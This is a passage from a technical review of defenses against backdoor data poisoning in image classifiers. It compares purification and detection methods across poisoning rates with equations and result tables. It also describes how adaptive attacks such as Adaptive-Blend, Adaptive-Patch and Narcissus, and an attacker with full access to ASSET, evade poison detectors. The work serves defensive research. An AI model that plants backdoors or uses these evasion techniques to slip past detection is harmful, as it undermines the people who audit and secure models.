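FE-tuning also lowers clean accuracy by almost three points on average, because the network's last layer isn't fitted to the task. In tests on GTSRB, the ASR of both methods rose again as tuning continued, which Min and colleagues interpret as the model gradually recovering its old backdoor features.

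### Feature Shift Tuning

Their main proposal, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), lets the last layer learn but penalizes it for returning to its old weights. If $w$ is the last layer's weights, $w^{\text{ori}}$ its original backdoored weights and $\theta$ the weights of the rest of the network, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ L(\theta,w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2 = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2 .$$

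$L$ is the ordinary classification error on the tuning set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product is large when the new weights point the same way as the old ones.

Without the constraint on length, the penalty would have no lower limit: the optimizer could keep making $w$ longer in the direction opposite to $w^{\text{ori}}$ and ignore the classification error. With the length fixed at $C = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$, the penalty becomes

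$$\alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle = \alpha\,C^2\cos\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the new and the old weights. It can never fall below $-\alpha C^2$.

The algorithm starts from random last-layer weights and the backdoored model's other weights. For each batch of tuning images, with learning rate $\eta$, it makes these updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

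$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla_w L + \alpha\,w^{\text{ori}}\right)$$

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\,\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$$

The penalty thus subtracts the same small multiple of the old weights at every step. ResNet-18's last layer has 5,120 weights on CIFAR-10 (512 features times ten classes), and random weights in that many dimensions are nearly always almost at a right angle to the old ones, so the penalty starts close to zero. It is meant to keep the last layer from drifting back toward the old weights, which can happen in FT-init, and to push it somewhat past the right angle. The features then have to change for the model to classify clean images correctly.

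Min and colleagues use the old last layer as a stand-in for the backdoor features, because a defender has no triggered images to compute those features from. They would have preferred to push the features away directly.

FST takes 10 passes through the tuning set on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for FE-tuning, FT-init, NGF and FT+SAM. In the main ResNet-18 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it reduced ASR to at most 3.24% at poisoning rates from 0.15% to 5%, and in further tests at 10%, 20% and 30% it reduced ASR to at most 3.33%. It still worked with a tuning set of only 50 images. It usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to two points, but at a 5% poisoning rate it lowered the clean accuracy of the BadNets model on GTSRB from 98.85% to 94.05%.

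Results on CIFAR-10 seem fairly insensitive to $\alpha$, although its value depends on the model. Min and colleagues used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for SwinTransformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. FST lowered that network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over five points.

FST is not immune to low rates either. Against LC, the ASR after FST rises on every CIFAR-10 network they tried when the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%:

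| Network | LC at 1%, after FST | LC at 0.5%, after FST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.30% | 1.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.51% | 17.22% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2.52% | 13.68% |
| VGG19-BN | 0.88% | 13.09% |

On ResNet-50 at 0.5%, i-BAU (5.66%) and NGF (13.24%) both did better than FST. And these are the inventors' own figures.

### A lower rate helps some defenses and hurts others

The comparison between FST and earlier defenses covers poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. FT+SAM and NGF swap places on SIG over this range, and the order also changes on several other attacks.

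| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | ANP | i-BAU | FT+SAM | NGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.99% | 0.52% | 1.84% | 2.99% | 2.58% |
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 0.78% | 2.93% | 23.72% | 6.69% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 12.12% | 10.01% | 43.04% | 10.16% |
| Blended | 5% | 99.76% | 5.31% | 43.51% | 40.80% | 21.24% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12% | 1.18% | 24.57% | 14.59% | 10.73% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46% | 7.92% | 15.73% | 29.32% | 10.03% |
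| SSBA | 5% | 97.39% | 1.17% | 6.76% | 2.69% | 2.57% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54% | 0.59% | 4.66% | 2.35% | 4.99% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20% | 0.87% | 1.62% | 1.98% | 2.29% |
| LC | 5% | 99.97% | 4.77% | 42.27% | 19.34% | 25.02% |
| LC | 1% | 99.16% | 4.18% | 10.33% | 27.88% | 59.08% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 98.17% | 81.94% | 84.37% | 51.96% |

The table omits WaNet because every defense reduces its ASR to below 2% at every poisoning rate, so the results don't distinguish between them. At 0.5%, the undefended ASR is only 16.56%, so a low ASR after defense isn't evidence of a strong defense. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to the SSBA row at 0.5%.

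Against BadNets, all four defenses get worse as the poisoning rate falls, and FT+SAM worsens by far the most. Against Blended, i-BAU improves as the rate falls, with ASR dropping from 43.51% at a 5% rate to 15.73% at 0.5%. The undefended ASR fell by only seven points over the same range, so a weaker attack explains little of the improvement. FT+SAM first improves against Blended as the rate falls, then gets worse.

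The largest reversal is in the LC rows. At 1%, the order from best to worst is ANP, i-BAU, FT+SAM, NGF. At 0.5%, NGF is best and ANP is worst, with the other two unchanged. NGF is still a weak defense at that rate, since the backdoor works on half of the triggered images.

Some of ANP's jump from 4.18% to 98.17% may come from how Min and colleagues set its threshold, which determines how many neurons it prunes. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results that combined a low ASR with good accuracy. A real defender couldn't choose this way because they can't measure ASR. ANP seems to have pruned far more neurons at 1%, where clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points, than at 0.5%, where it fell by 2.4 points. Pruning more at 0.5% might have removed more of the backdoor but reduced accuracy further.

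Because each cell is a single run, the next table shows whether three of the clearest trends also appear on other networks. All three are on CIFAR-10, with an undefended ASR above 80%.

| Defense and attack | Network | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP against LC | ResNet-18 | 4.77% | 4.18% | 98.17% |
| | ResNet-50 | 6.20% | 15.49% | 62.14% |
| | DenseNet-161 | 98.16% | 99.72% | 98.52% |
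| i-BAU against Blended | ResNet-18 | 43.51% | 24.57% | 15.73% |
| | ResNet-50 | 6.72% | 37.86% | 42.61% |
| | DenseNet-161 | 6.31% | 4.97% | 23.76% |
| FT+SAM against BadNets | ResNet-18 | 2.99% | 23.72% | 43.04% |
| | ResNet-50 | 4.17% | 5.93% | 3.96% |
| | DenseNet-161 | 14.53% | 3.76% | 4.30% |

ANP also struggles against LC at low poisoning rates on ResNet-50, and on DenseNet-161 it fails at every rate. The other two trends don't carry over. As the rate falls, i-BAU gets better against Blended on ResNet-18 but much worse on ResNet-50. It also gets worse on GTSRB, from 8.42% at a 5% rate to 63.11% at 0.5%. These results therefore don't show that i-BAU is good at low rates or that FT+SAM is bad at them. The effect of the rate depends on the network and the dataset, and some of it is probably chance.

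i-BAU looks unreliable in later work too. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that it performs poorly against most attacks, and that SAU, the related method, is largely ineffective against SIG. That paper proposes a competing method, however.

### Purification against Adaptive-Blend

Adaptive-Blend is a good test of the tangled-features explanation because it was designed to tangle the features of triggered and clean images. It combines a poisoning rate of only 0.3% with correctly labeled trigger images, so that the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. In the t-SNE plots, triggered and clean images are tightly mixed, as intended.

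Min and colleagues tested seven defenses against it on five network-dataset pairs. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) after defense, and the first four columns are for CIFAR-10.

| Defense | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | VGG19-BN | ResNet-18 on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.03% | 74.57% | 51.77% | 66.84% | 92.43% |
| ANP | 3.85% | 14.57% | 23.56% | 54.02% | 25.50% |
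| i-BAU | 15.49% | 32.12% | 7.87% | 27.38% | 0.25% |
| FT+SAM | 42.25% | 23.71% | 15.19% | 14.57% | 60.79% |
| NGF | 28.52% | 17.54% | 4.05% | 33.48% | 50.22% |
| FT-init | 48.67% | 19.49% | 3.95% | 51.82% | 69.49% |
| FE-tuning | 10.34% | 11.41% | 2.37% | 44.86% | 51.68% |
| FST | 1.37% | 1.42% | 1.33% | 45.44% | 0.68% |

On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the results fit the explanation quite well. FST and FE-tuning, which force the features to shift, do far better than FT+SAM and FT-init. ANP also does well without forcing a shift, but it switches off neurons, so its success need not depend on whether the last layer can separate the two groups.

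The ranking on VGG19-BN is close to the reverse of the ResNet-18 order, even though the attack and the poisoning rate are the same. FT+SAM is best, ANP is worst, and FST ranks fifth of the seven, leaving an ASR of 45.44%. VGG19-BN ends in several linear layers instead of one. Min and colleagues found that penalizing only the last of them failed, so they extended the penalty to all of them. This helped in their other VGG19-BN tests but evidently not enough here.

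They also strengthened the tangling in a version of the attack that used a patch as the trigger. With 150 correctly labeled trigger images, FST reduced the ASR from 96.77% to 0.28%. With 450, FST reduced it from 54.23% to 5.42%. As the explanation predicts, more tangling made a weaker backdoor harder to remove completely, although the ASRs left after FST are small.

### The rival explanation: how well the model fits the tuning set

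Wu and colleagues also observed that fine-tuning works better at high poisoning rates, but they suggest this is because models poisoned at low rates already make few errors on the tuning set, so fine-tuning changes them little and the backdoor survives.

In the experiment with the LC attack on CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, accuracy on the tuning set was 99% at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at a 10% rate. Fine-tuning also changed the neurons' average activity on triggered images much less at 5% than at 10%.

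LC is an unfortunate example for this argument. At a 10% rate it poisons every image of the target class, so the model never trains on an unaltered one. If the model gets 99% of the other nine classes right, and the tuning set has equal numbers from each class, an overall accuracy of 92% means that it recognizes only about 29% of clean target-class images:

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.29 \approx 0.92 .$$

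The seven-point drop could therefore come entirely from one class in which the attacker has poisoned every image. Fine-tuning would then change the model a lot because it has to teach the model that class. This might not happen with an attack that relabels images from other classes.

This explanation has a second problem when applied to the results of Min and colleagues. Their tuning images were new to the model, so test accuracy is a reasonable estimate of how well the model fitted the tuning images. Test accuracy was 94.36% at a 10% poisoning rate and 95.13% at 1% for Blended, and 93.11% and 94.52% for BadNets. Linear probing succeeded at 10% and failed completely at 1%, and it is hard to see how a difference of about one point in accuracy could be responsible. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the size of the gradients, though, so this doesn't settle the question.

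How closely a model already fits the tuning images may explain why two studies disagree about the same attack at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning achieved little against Blended at 10% poisoning, whereas Min and colleagues found that it worked. Zhu and colleagues took their tuning set from the model's training images, which a model fits almost perfectly. The studies also used different networks and tuning set sizes, so this explanation is only a suggestion.

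Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this difference directly in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*. They held out 5% of the training data and compared tuning on those unseen images with tuning on an equal number of seen images, which had been used in training. They also tried images with altered brightness, synthetic images and pictures from another dataset, and ran each experiment five times. Seen images preserved clean accuracy best. Unseen images often removed more of the backdoor, most clearly for plain fine-tuning against Blended. Wei and colleagues think this is because tuning on unseen images moves the model further from its backdoored starting point. Where seen images already worked well, unseen images sometimes made the ASR less predictable.

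So fit probably matters, but unseen data may only be enough to make plain fine-tuning work at higher poisoning rates. The default rate in these experiments was 10%, and Min and colleagues used unseen images throughout and still saw fine-tuning fail at 1%.

Wu and colleagues explain pruning differently, suggesting that a stronger backdoor makes its neurons easier to identify. Against SIG, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. After pruning, triggered images still clustered in the t-SNE plot at 5% but were scattered at 10%. The neuron count alone can't confirm the explanation, because it includes any harmless neurons that ANP removed by mistake. SIG, like LC, also poisons every image in the target class at 10%. In Min and colleagues' tests, ANP reduced SIG's attack success rate to 1.89%, 3.68% and 1.44% at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, so if the backdoor neurons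 did become harder to find at lower rates, it made little difference there.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that varies fit and tangling independently could distinguish the two explanations. It could use a dirty-label attack such as Blended, which would not use up the target class. One could train models at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, then tune each on seen images and, separately, on unseen images, with the same number of images and the same learning rates. If fit decides the outcome, models with similar error on the tuning set should have similar ASRs whatever the poisoning rate. If tangling decides it, linear probing should fail at 1% even with unseen images and succeed at 10% even with seen ones.

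Linear probing is the most useful defense for this because it cannot change the features. With plain fine-tuning, a larger error on the tuning set also changes the features more, so the two causes are again hard to separate.

A further test would keep the poisoning rate at 10% but entangle the backdoor and clean features by adding triggered images with correct labels, as Adaptive-Blend does. Accuracy on the tuning set should barely change, so if linear probing stopped working, the entanglement would be responsible. The reverse test, separating the features at 1%, is harder because there is no obvious way to do it without also changing the attack.

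Varying the dataset size would also help, since Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean examples can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of poisoned ones. Each condition would need several runs. The experiment would take little compute by current standards because ResNet-18 trains quickly on CIFAR-10. Public software already implements most of the attacks and defenses.

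### Low rates in purification papers from 2026

Not all recent papers test the poisoning rates at which fine-tuning failed. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes DiSP, a purification method for models that process images and text, and varies the poisoning rate from 10% to 50%. DiSP keeps the ASR below 3% throughout, and the competing methods generally improve as the rate falls. Pruning almost matches DiSP at 10%, which is the lowest rate tested, so the ranking below 10% is unknown.

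*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests poisoning rates as low as 0.1%, though its main experiments use 50%. Its method, CleanSight, does not change the model's weights. It looks for abnormal attention between image and text when the model receives an input. At a 10% poisoning rate, CleanSight reduces the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 98.8% to 0%. At 0.1%, the ASR is already 0% without a defense for all three attacks tested, so this result provides no evidence about CleanSight. The model in this test is LLaVA-7B, and a poisoning rate high enough to backdoor a small image classifier may be too low to backdoor a model of this kind.

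*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a working attack at a 1% poisoning rate, but its defense acts during training. The defense adds a decoy branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch learns the backdoor faster at higher poisoning rates, so low rates are harder for this defense. At 1%, it still inhibits most of the backdoor, with somewhat lower clean accuracy for BadNets and Blended.

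For clean-label attacks, that paper defines the poisoning rate as a share of the target class, and it leaves SIG and the label-consistent attack out of the 1% test because they were too weak. Even with 10% of the target class poisoned, the label-consistent attack had an ASR of only 1.78% without a defense. On CIFAR-10, that would be 1% of the whole dataset, and at that rate the attack reached 99.16% in Min and colleagues' experiments. Versions of the same attack can evidently differ so much in strength that the hardest test for a defense in one paper is too weak to use in another.

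## Experiments on finding poisoned samples at low rates

A defender who still has the training data can search it for poisoned samples instead of repairing the model. Most detectors train an ordinary model that learns the backdoor from the suspect data, then look for samples on which its behavior is unusual. When poison is rare, the difference between poisoned and clean samples may be too small to detect. Some attackers also deliberately suppress this difference, usually at low poisoning rates, so a controlled comparison is needed to tell whether the low rate or the attack's design made a detector fail.

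### Four detectors and the signals they need

Activation clustering divides the features of all images with a given label into two groups using k-means clustering. It then treats one group, usually the smaller, as poison. K-means is designed to minimize variation within the groups, so the method works only if the division between poisoned and clean images is the most obvious one in the class.

Suppose poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, and their average lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average. Splitting them off removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ of the variation. Cutting the clean images down the middle along their widest direction removes about $0.64\sigma^2$, if they follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. As a rough rule, the poison wins when

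$$\Delta \ >\ \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, with images relabeled from other classes, the required gap is about $1.7\sigma$ at a 5% poisoning rate, $2.8\sigma$ at 1%, $4.7\sigma$ at 0.3% and $11\sigma$ at 0.05%. Spectral signatures, the filter Tran and colleagues analyzed, depends on the same quantity, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$.

SCAn treats each feature vector as a class average plus a variation, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates that distribution with the help of some clean images, then uses a statistical test to check whether two averages explain a class much better than one. For a class of $n$ images, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, the evidence for two averages grows roughly as $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$, where $D$ is the gap between the averages in units of the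 ordinary variation. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this is close to the number of poisoned images times $D^2$, so 50 poisoned images give about a tenth of the evidence that 500 give with the same gap.

ABL instead isolates the samples whose loss (the model's error on them) falls fastest early in training. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and faster still with more poison or a stronger trigger. BadNets was an exception. The model learned its poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones, perhaps because the random cropping and flipping of images during training disturbs its small trigger patch. Wu and colleagues also found that poisoned samples produce large gradients in similar directions, since they all lead to one class, but at a 0.1% poisoning rate there are too few of them to dominate training.

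### When ABL isolates the wrong images

Whether ABL isolates poisoned images can depend entirely on the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with the LC attack and used ABL to isolate 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. All 500 were clean when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all 500 were poisoned when it was 10%.

ABL then trains the model to raise its error on the isolated images. At the 10% rate, all 500 isolated images carry the trigger and the target label, so the model can raise its error by no longer using the trigger to predict that label. The other 4,500 poisoned images carry the same trigger, so unlearning these 500 weakens the whole backdoor. At the 5% rate, none of the isolated images contain the trigger. Unlearning them makes the model worse on 500 clean images without weakening the backdoor, and all 2,500 poisoned images stay in the training data.

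Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger loss gap at the higher rate. But a small gap doesn't fully explain the result at 5%. If ABL had picked its 500 images at random, about 25 would have been poisoned, and the chance of picking none is below one in a hundred billion. The model must have learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones. This is plausible for LC, because the attacker distorts each image before adding the trigger, which makes its content harder to learn.

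The perfect score at 10% is also less impressive than it looks, because LC has poisoned the entire target class at that rate and any image that ABL isolates from that class counts as a hit. The jump from 0 to 500 may therefore be due as much to the design of LC as to the rate.

### Detectors that concentrate the poison

Newer detectors try to strengthen the signal before they look for it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, propose confusion training. It needs a small set of clean images and begins with a model trained on the suspect data in the usual way. Training then continues on two kinds of batches at once: ordinary batches from the suspect data, and clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The combined loss is

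$$L_{\text{ct}} = \frac{L_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,L_{\text{mislabeled}}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is large enough to give the wrong labels most of the weight. The labels change at every step, so the model can't simply memorize them.

This training ruins the model's ability to recognize ordinary objects. But none of the mislabeled images contains the trigger, so the model still associates the trigger with the target class. A training image is therefore suspicious if the model still predicts its given label. Confusion training runs for several rounds, and after each round it discards some of the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the rounds discard nine-tenths of the clean ones, the poisoning rate among the remaining images rises from 0.05% to 0.5%.

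*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) has a similar aim but uses a detector that alternates between two steps. One lowers a loss on a small set of clean images, and the other raises the loss on the suspect data. The steps roughly cancel out for the clean images in the suspect data. The poisoned images go through only the second step, so they should end up with a high loss.

This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because most batches contain few or no poisoned images and the second step acts almost entirely on clean ones. ASSET therefore trains a small extra network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. To choose a cutoff, it fits a bell curve to the lowest-loss half of the dataset and flags images that would be extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate, provided it is below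 50%.

Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. The lowest possible error for telling two known distributions apart is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\mathrm{TV}\right),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the distributions do not overlap. If poisoned images never occur naturally, a perfect detector exists. This does not contradict the impossibility results of Khaddaj and colleagues and Pichler and colleagues, because a defender knows neither distribution exactly, and triggers such as a hat on a cat do occur naturally.

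These methods can fail when the clean set they need contains a few poisoned images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing some of the clean images with poisoned ones. A detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequency spectrum caught 99.95% of BadNets images when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. The purification method i-BAU also did worse. Against BadNets on GTSRB, it left an ASR of 12.58% with a clean tuning set of 1,000 images and 81.82% when eight of them were poisoned.

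A low poisoning rate helps the defender here. A random sample of 1,000 images from the suspect data will contain about ten poisoned images at a 1% rate and about one at 0.1%. At 0.05%, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none.

Zeng and colleagues found that several existing methods for selecting clean data did worse than random selection. In a test with the Narcissus attack, one method chose only poisoned images, while a random selection would have been 90% clean. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels but little better than chance when the labels were correct. Zeng and colleagues' own method, META-SIFT, looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part makes as many errors as possible on the other. They report that it selects sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

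*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that doesn't need a clean set. It relies on the observation that small disturbances change a backdoored model's answers less on poisoned images than on clean ones. The method picks out some images that are probably clean, makes the model unlearn them and retrains it on the rest. The resulting model handles the backdoor well and ordinary images badly, so images that it misclassifies are probably clean. Pu and colleagues report an average ASR of almost 0.00% over eight attacks and four datasets, which would be remarkable for a defense that also doesn't require the poisoning rate. However, these are the inventors' own figures, and the average could be this low even if the defense sometimes fails at the lowest rates.

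### From 25 to 25,000 poisoned images

Pan and colleagues compared eight detectors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at poisoning rates from 0.05% to 50%. The table shows how many poisoned images six of the detectors missed.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Activation clustering | ABL | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.05% | 25 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
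| BadNets | 1% | 500 | 37 | 23 | 416 | 32 | 0 | 17 |
| BadNets | 5% | 2,500 | 109 | 109 | 238 | 365 | 20 | 13 |
| BadNets | 20% | 10,000 | 817 | 170 | 1,086 | 4,590 | 16 | 7 |
| BadNets | 50% | 25,000 | 7,963 | 158 | 774 | 1,944 | 25,000 | 4 |
| Blended | 0.05% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Blended | 1% | 500 | 86 | 44 | 49 | 41 | 16 | 2 |
| Blended | 5% | 2,500 | 6 | 5 | 866 | 1,023 | 33 | 0 |
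| Blended | 20% | 10,000 | 226 | 27 | 306 | 4,965 | 3,659 | 13 |
| Blended | 50% | 25,000 | 9,568 | 1,023 | 1,514 | 13,959 | 25,000 | 8 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that most existing detectors work better at small poisoning rates. This is true when detectors are judged by how many poisoned images they miss, which matters most for the retrained model. Pan and colleagues count more than 30 missed images as a failure, because that many can still give an ASR above 30%. By this rule, spectral signatures succeeds against BadNets at a 0.05% rate even though it found none of the poisoned images, because there were only 25.

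Spectral signatures finds 93% of the images poisoned by BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate but none at 0.05%, and SPECTRE falls from 95% to 8%. The signal both methods rely on fades when poison is rare. ASSET and confusion training, which concentrate the poison, still find at least 21 of the 25 poisoned images at 0.05% for both attacks.

The ranking also changes with the poisoning rate. Against Blended, at a 1% rate, confusion training misses 16 poisoned images and spectral signatures misses 86. At 5%, confusion training misses 33, just over the limit for failure, and spectral signatures misses 6. Against BadNets, ABL does much better than activation clustering at 1% and somewhat worse at 5%.

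These comparisons make some of the older methods look better than they are. At a 5% rate against BadNets, the published detection rates imply that spectral signatures flagged about 3,750 images (2,390 poisoned and 1,360 clean). ABL also flagged about 3,750. That is 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, and the same ratio appears in other tests in the paper. The researchers evidently used the true poisoning rate to set these cutoffs, which a real defender couldn't do. At a 0.05% rate, ABL found 18 poisoned images by flagging only about 38. If it had flagged 500, as in Wu and colleagues' LC test, at least 475 would have been clean.

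Activation clustering has the opposite problem. In the same BadNets test, it flagged 40% of all clean images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 93.4% to 76.9%. One would expect this if k-means often splits the clean images of a class in half.

Some of the variation is probably noise. ABL missed 1,023 poisoned images against Blended at a 5% poisoning rate, so it found 59% of the poison, but it found 93.4% under the same conditions in the paper's main comparison.

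### Why rare poison can also be easier to find

Several detectors find a larger share of the poisoned samples as the poisoning rate falls from very high to moderate. Against BadNets, ABL finds 54% of them at a 20% rate, 85% at 5% and 94% at 1%. This contradicts the prediction that ABL's recall falls as poison becomes rarer, and it differs from the pattern that Wu and colleagues saw with LC. But the two tests measure different things. Wu and colleagues looked at the 500 images that ABL ranks highest, whereas the cutoff in Pan and colleagues' test would take in 15,000 images at a 20% rate, and the top 500 of those could still all be poisoned.

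Spectral signatures improves from 68% at a 50% rate to 96% at 5%. At a 20% rate, poisoned images make up about two-thirds of the target class. Clean images then become the outliers, so a filter that removes outliers starts removing clean images. Confusion training fails completely at a 50% rate, which Pan and colleagues attribute to settings that its inventors tuned for small rates.

A low poisoning rate could help a detector that searches for local outliers, meaning samples unusually far from their nearest neighbors. Suppose it compares each image with its 50 nearest neighbors in feature space. A tight group of 500 poisoned images would look ordinary, because each has plenty of close neighbors that are also poisoned. In a group of 25, each image has only 24 such neighbors, so at least 26 of the 50 must be clean images further away, which would make the poisoned image stand out. This requires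 the poisoned images to lie apart from the clean ones. None of the methods in the table works this way, so the table's figures do not test the idea.

### Attacks that hide the cluster

Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the assumption of separate features can try to violate it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested how far an attacker can do so in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They designed Adaptive-Blend, which mixes the features of poisoned and clean images, and a patch-based counterpart called Adaptive-Patch.

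Qi and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-20. They used 150 poisoned images with the target label (a poisoning rate of 0.3%) and averaged each result over three runs. They measured the separation between clean and poisoned features with the silhouette score, where a value near zero means that the groups overlap. The score was between 0.26 and 0.47 for six existing attacks, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

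Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all failed against both new attacks. Against Adaptive-Patch, spectral signatures found 10% of the poisoned samples and the other three detectors found none. The attack success rate after filtering and retraining was still at least 93%. Against Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poisoned samples, and the attack success rate fell only from 76.5% to 69.0%. SPECTRE had found at least 96% of the poisoned samples from each of the six existing attacks.

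Comparing plain Blended with Adaptive-Blend helps separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the adaptation. The paper on confusion training repeated this comparison on ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights as this ResNet-20. The table gives the share of poisoned images found.

| Detector | Blended, ResNet-20 | Adaptive-Blend, ResNet-20 | Blended, ResNet-18 | Adaptive-Blend, ResNet-18 |
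|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 91.8% | 51.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 65.6% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Confusion training | not tested | not tested | 100% | 96.2% |

On ResNet-20, activation clustering and SCAn find none of the poison even when the attacker makes no attempt to hide it, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend on that network doesn't show that the adaptation works. On ResNet-18, SCAn finds nearly all of the plain poison and none of the adaptive poison, so the adaptation is responsible for the failure. The same is true of SPECTRE on ResNet-20.

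The choice of network matters as much as the attack in some rows. Switching to ResNet-18 raises the share of Adaptive-Blend images that SPECTRE finds from 6.9% to 90.2%, and Qi and colleagues found that this network separates the poison from the clean images much more clearly. A defender can clean a dataset with one network and train another on it, so they could choose the network that detects poison better, though this doesn't always work. On GTSRB, SPECTRE with ResNet-18 found 98.7% of the plain Blended images but none of the adaptive ones, while confusion training found 98.3% of the adaptive ones.

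Some of the averages are also unstable. Activation clustering's average of 65.6% has a standard deviation of 46.4 points over three runs, so it probably found almost all the poisoned samples in two runs and none in the third.

In their study of latent separability, Qi and colleagues also cut the number of plain Blended images from 150 to 100 and then to 50. SPECTRE found 96.4%, 97.0% and 84.0% of them, respectively. With 50 images, the ASR was 69.7% without a defense and 8.7% after filtering, so SPECTRE still worked at a rate of 0.1%. It found none of the 25 Blended images in Pan and colleagues' test, so its limit may lie between 25 and 50 images, although the two studies used different networks.

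Adaptive attacks need a low poisoning rate to evade detection. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, or 2% of the dataset, the detectors started finding them again. With so many examples, the model learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the attacker's precautions. Hiding the poisoned images also weakens the backdoor. With 150 images, plain Blended had an undefended ASR of 89.0%, compared with 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend. The most heavily disguised version reached only 56.5%.

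### Failures that come from the trigger

Narcissus combines a very low poisoning rate with a trigger that resembles features of the target class. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it reached an ASR of 99.7% without a defense, using only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10. Their limit of 30 missed images would be far too high for this attack, because a defense could miss all 25 and still meet it.

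Six of the seven existing detectors found none of the 25 poisoned images. The seventh, Beatrix, which compares correlations between features, found three. ASSET found 23 and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.68%.

The low rate may explain why spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering failed against Narcissus, since they also found at most 3 of 25 BadNets images. But confusion training found 24 of 25 BadNets images and 23 of 25 Blended images at the same rate, so its failure against Narcissus must come from the trigger. Pan and colleagues point out that confusion training relies on destroying the ordinary features of a class while sparing the trigger. If the trigger is made of similar features, the method probably destroys both.

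A dynamic trigger may defeat detectors even at a high poisoning rate. When Pan and colleagues tested WaNet at a 10% rate, spectral signatures found 0.64% of the poisoned images and activation clustering found 8.3%. The confusion-training paper reports 94.8% for activation clustering against WaNet, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Differences in the attack's settings or in the software could explain the gap, so neither figure reliably shows how well activation clustering detects this attack.

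ASSET is also vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the detector. Pan and colleagues let such an attacker adjust the poisoned images to lower their loss. Against BadNets at a 5% rate, the share of poisoned images that ASSET found fell from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the model trained on the filtered data had an ASR of 58.3%. Unlearning the flagged images reduced the ASR to 3.21%. Against an adapted version of LC, however, ASSET wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning lowered accuracy to 71.2%.

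The attacks were much less effective when the defender used a different network from the one the attacker had prepared for. In that setting, ASSET found at least 83% of the poisoned samples in each of the seven attacks, and the attack success rate after retraining never exceeded 8.64%.

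## Large image benchmarks that vary the poisoning rate

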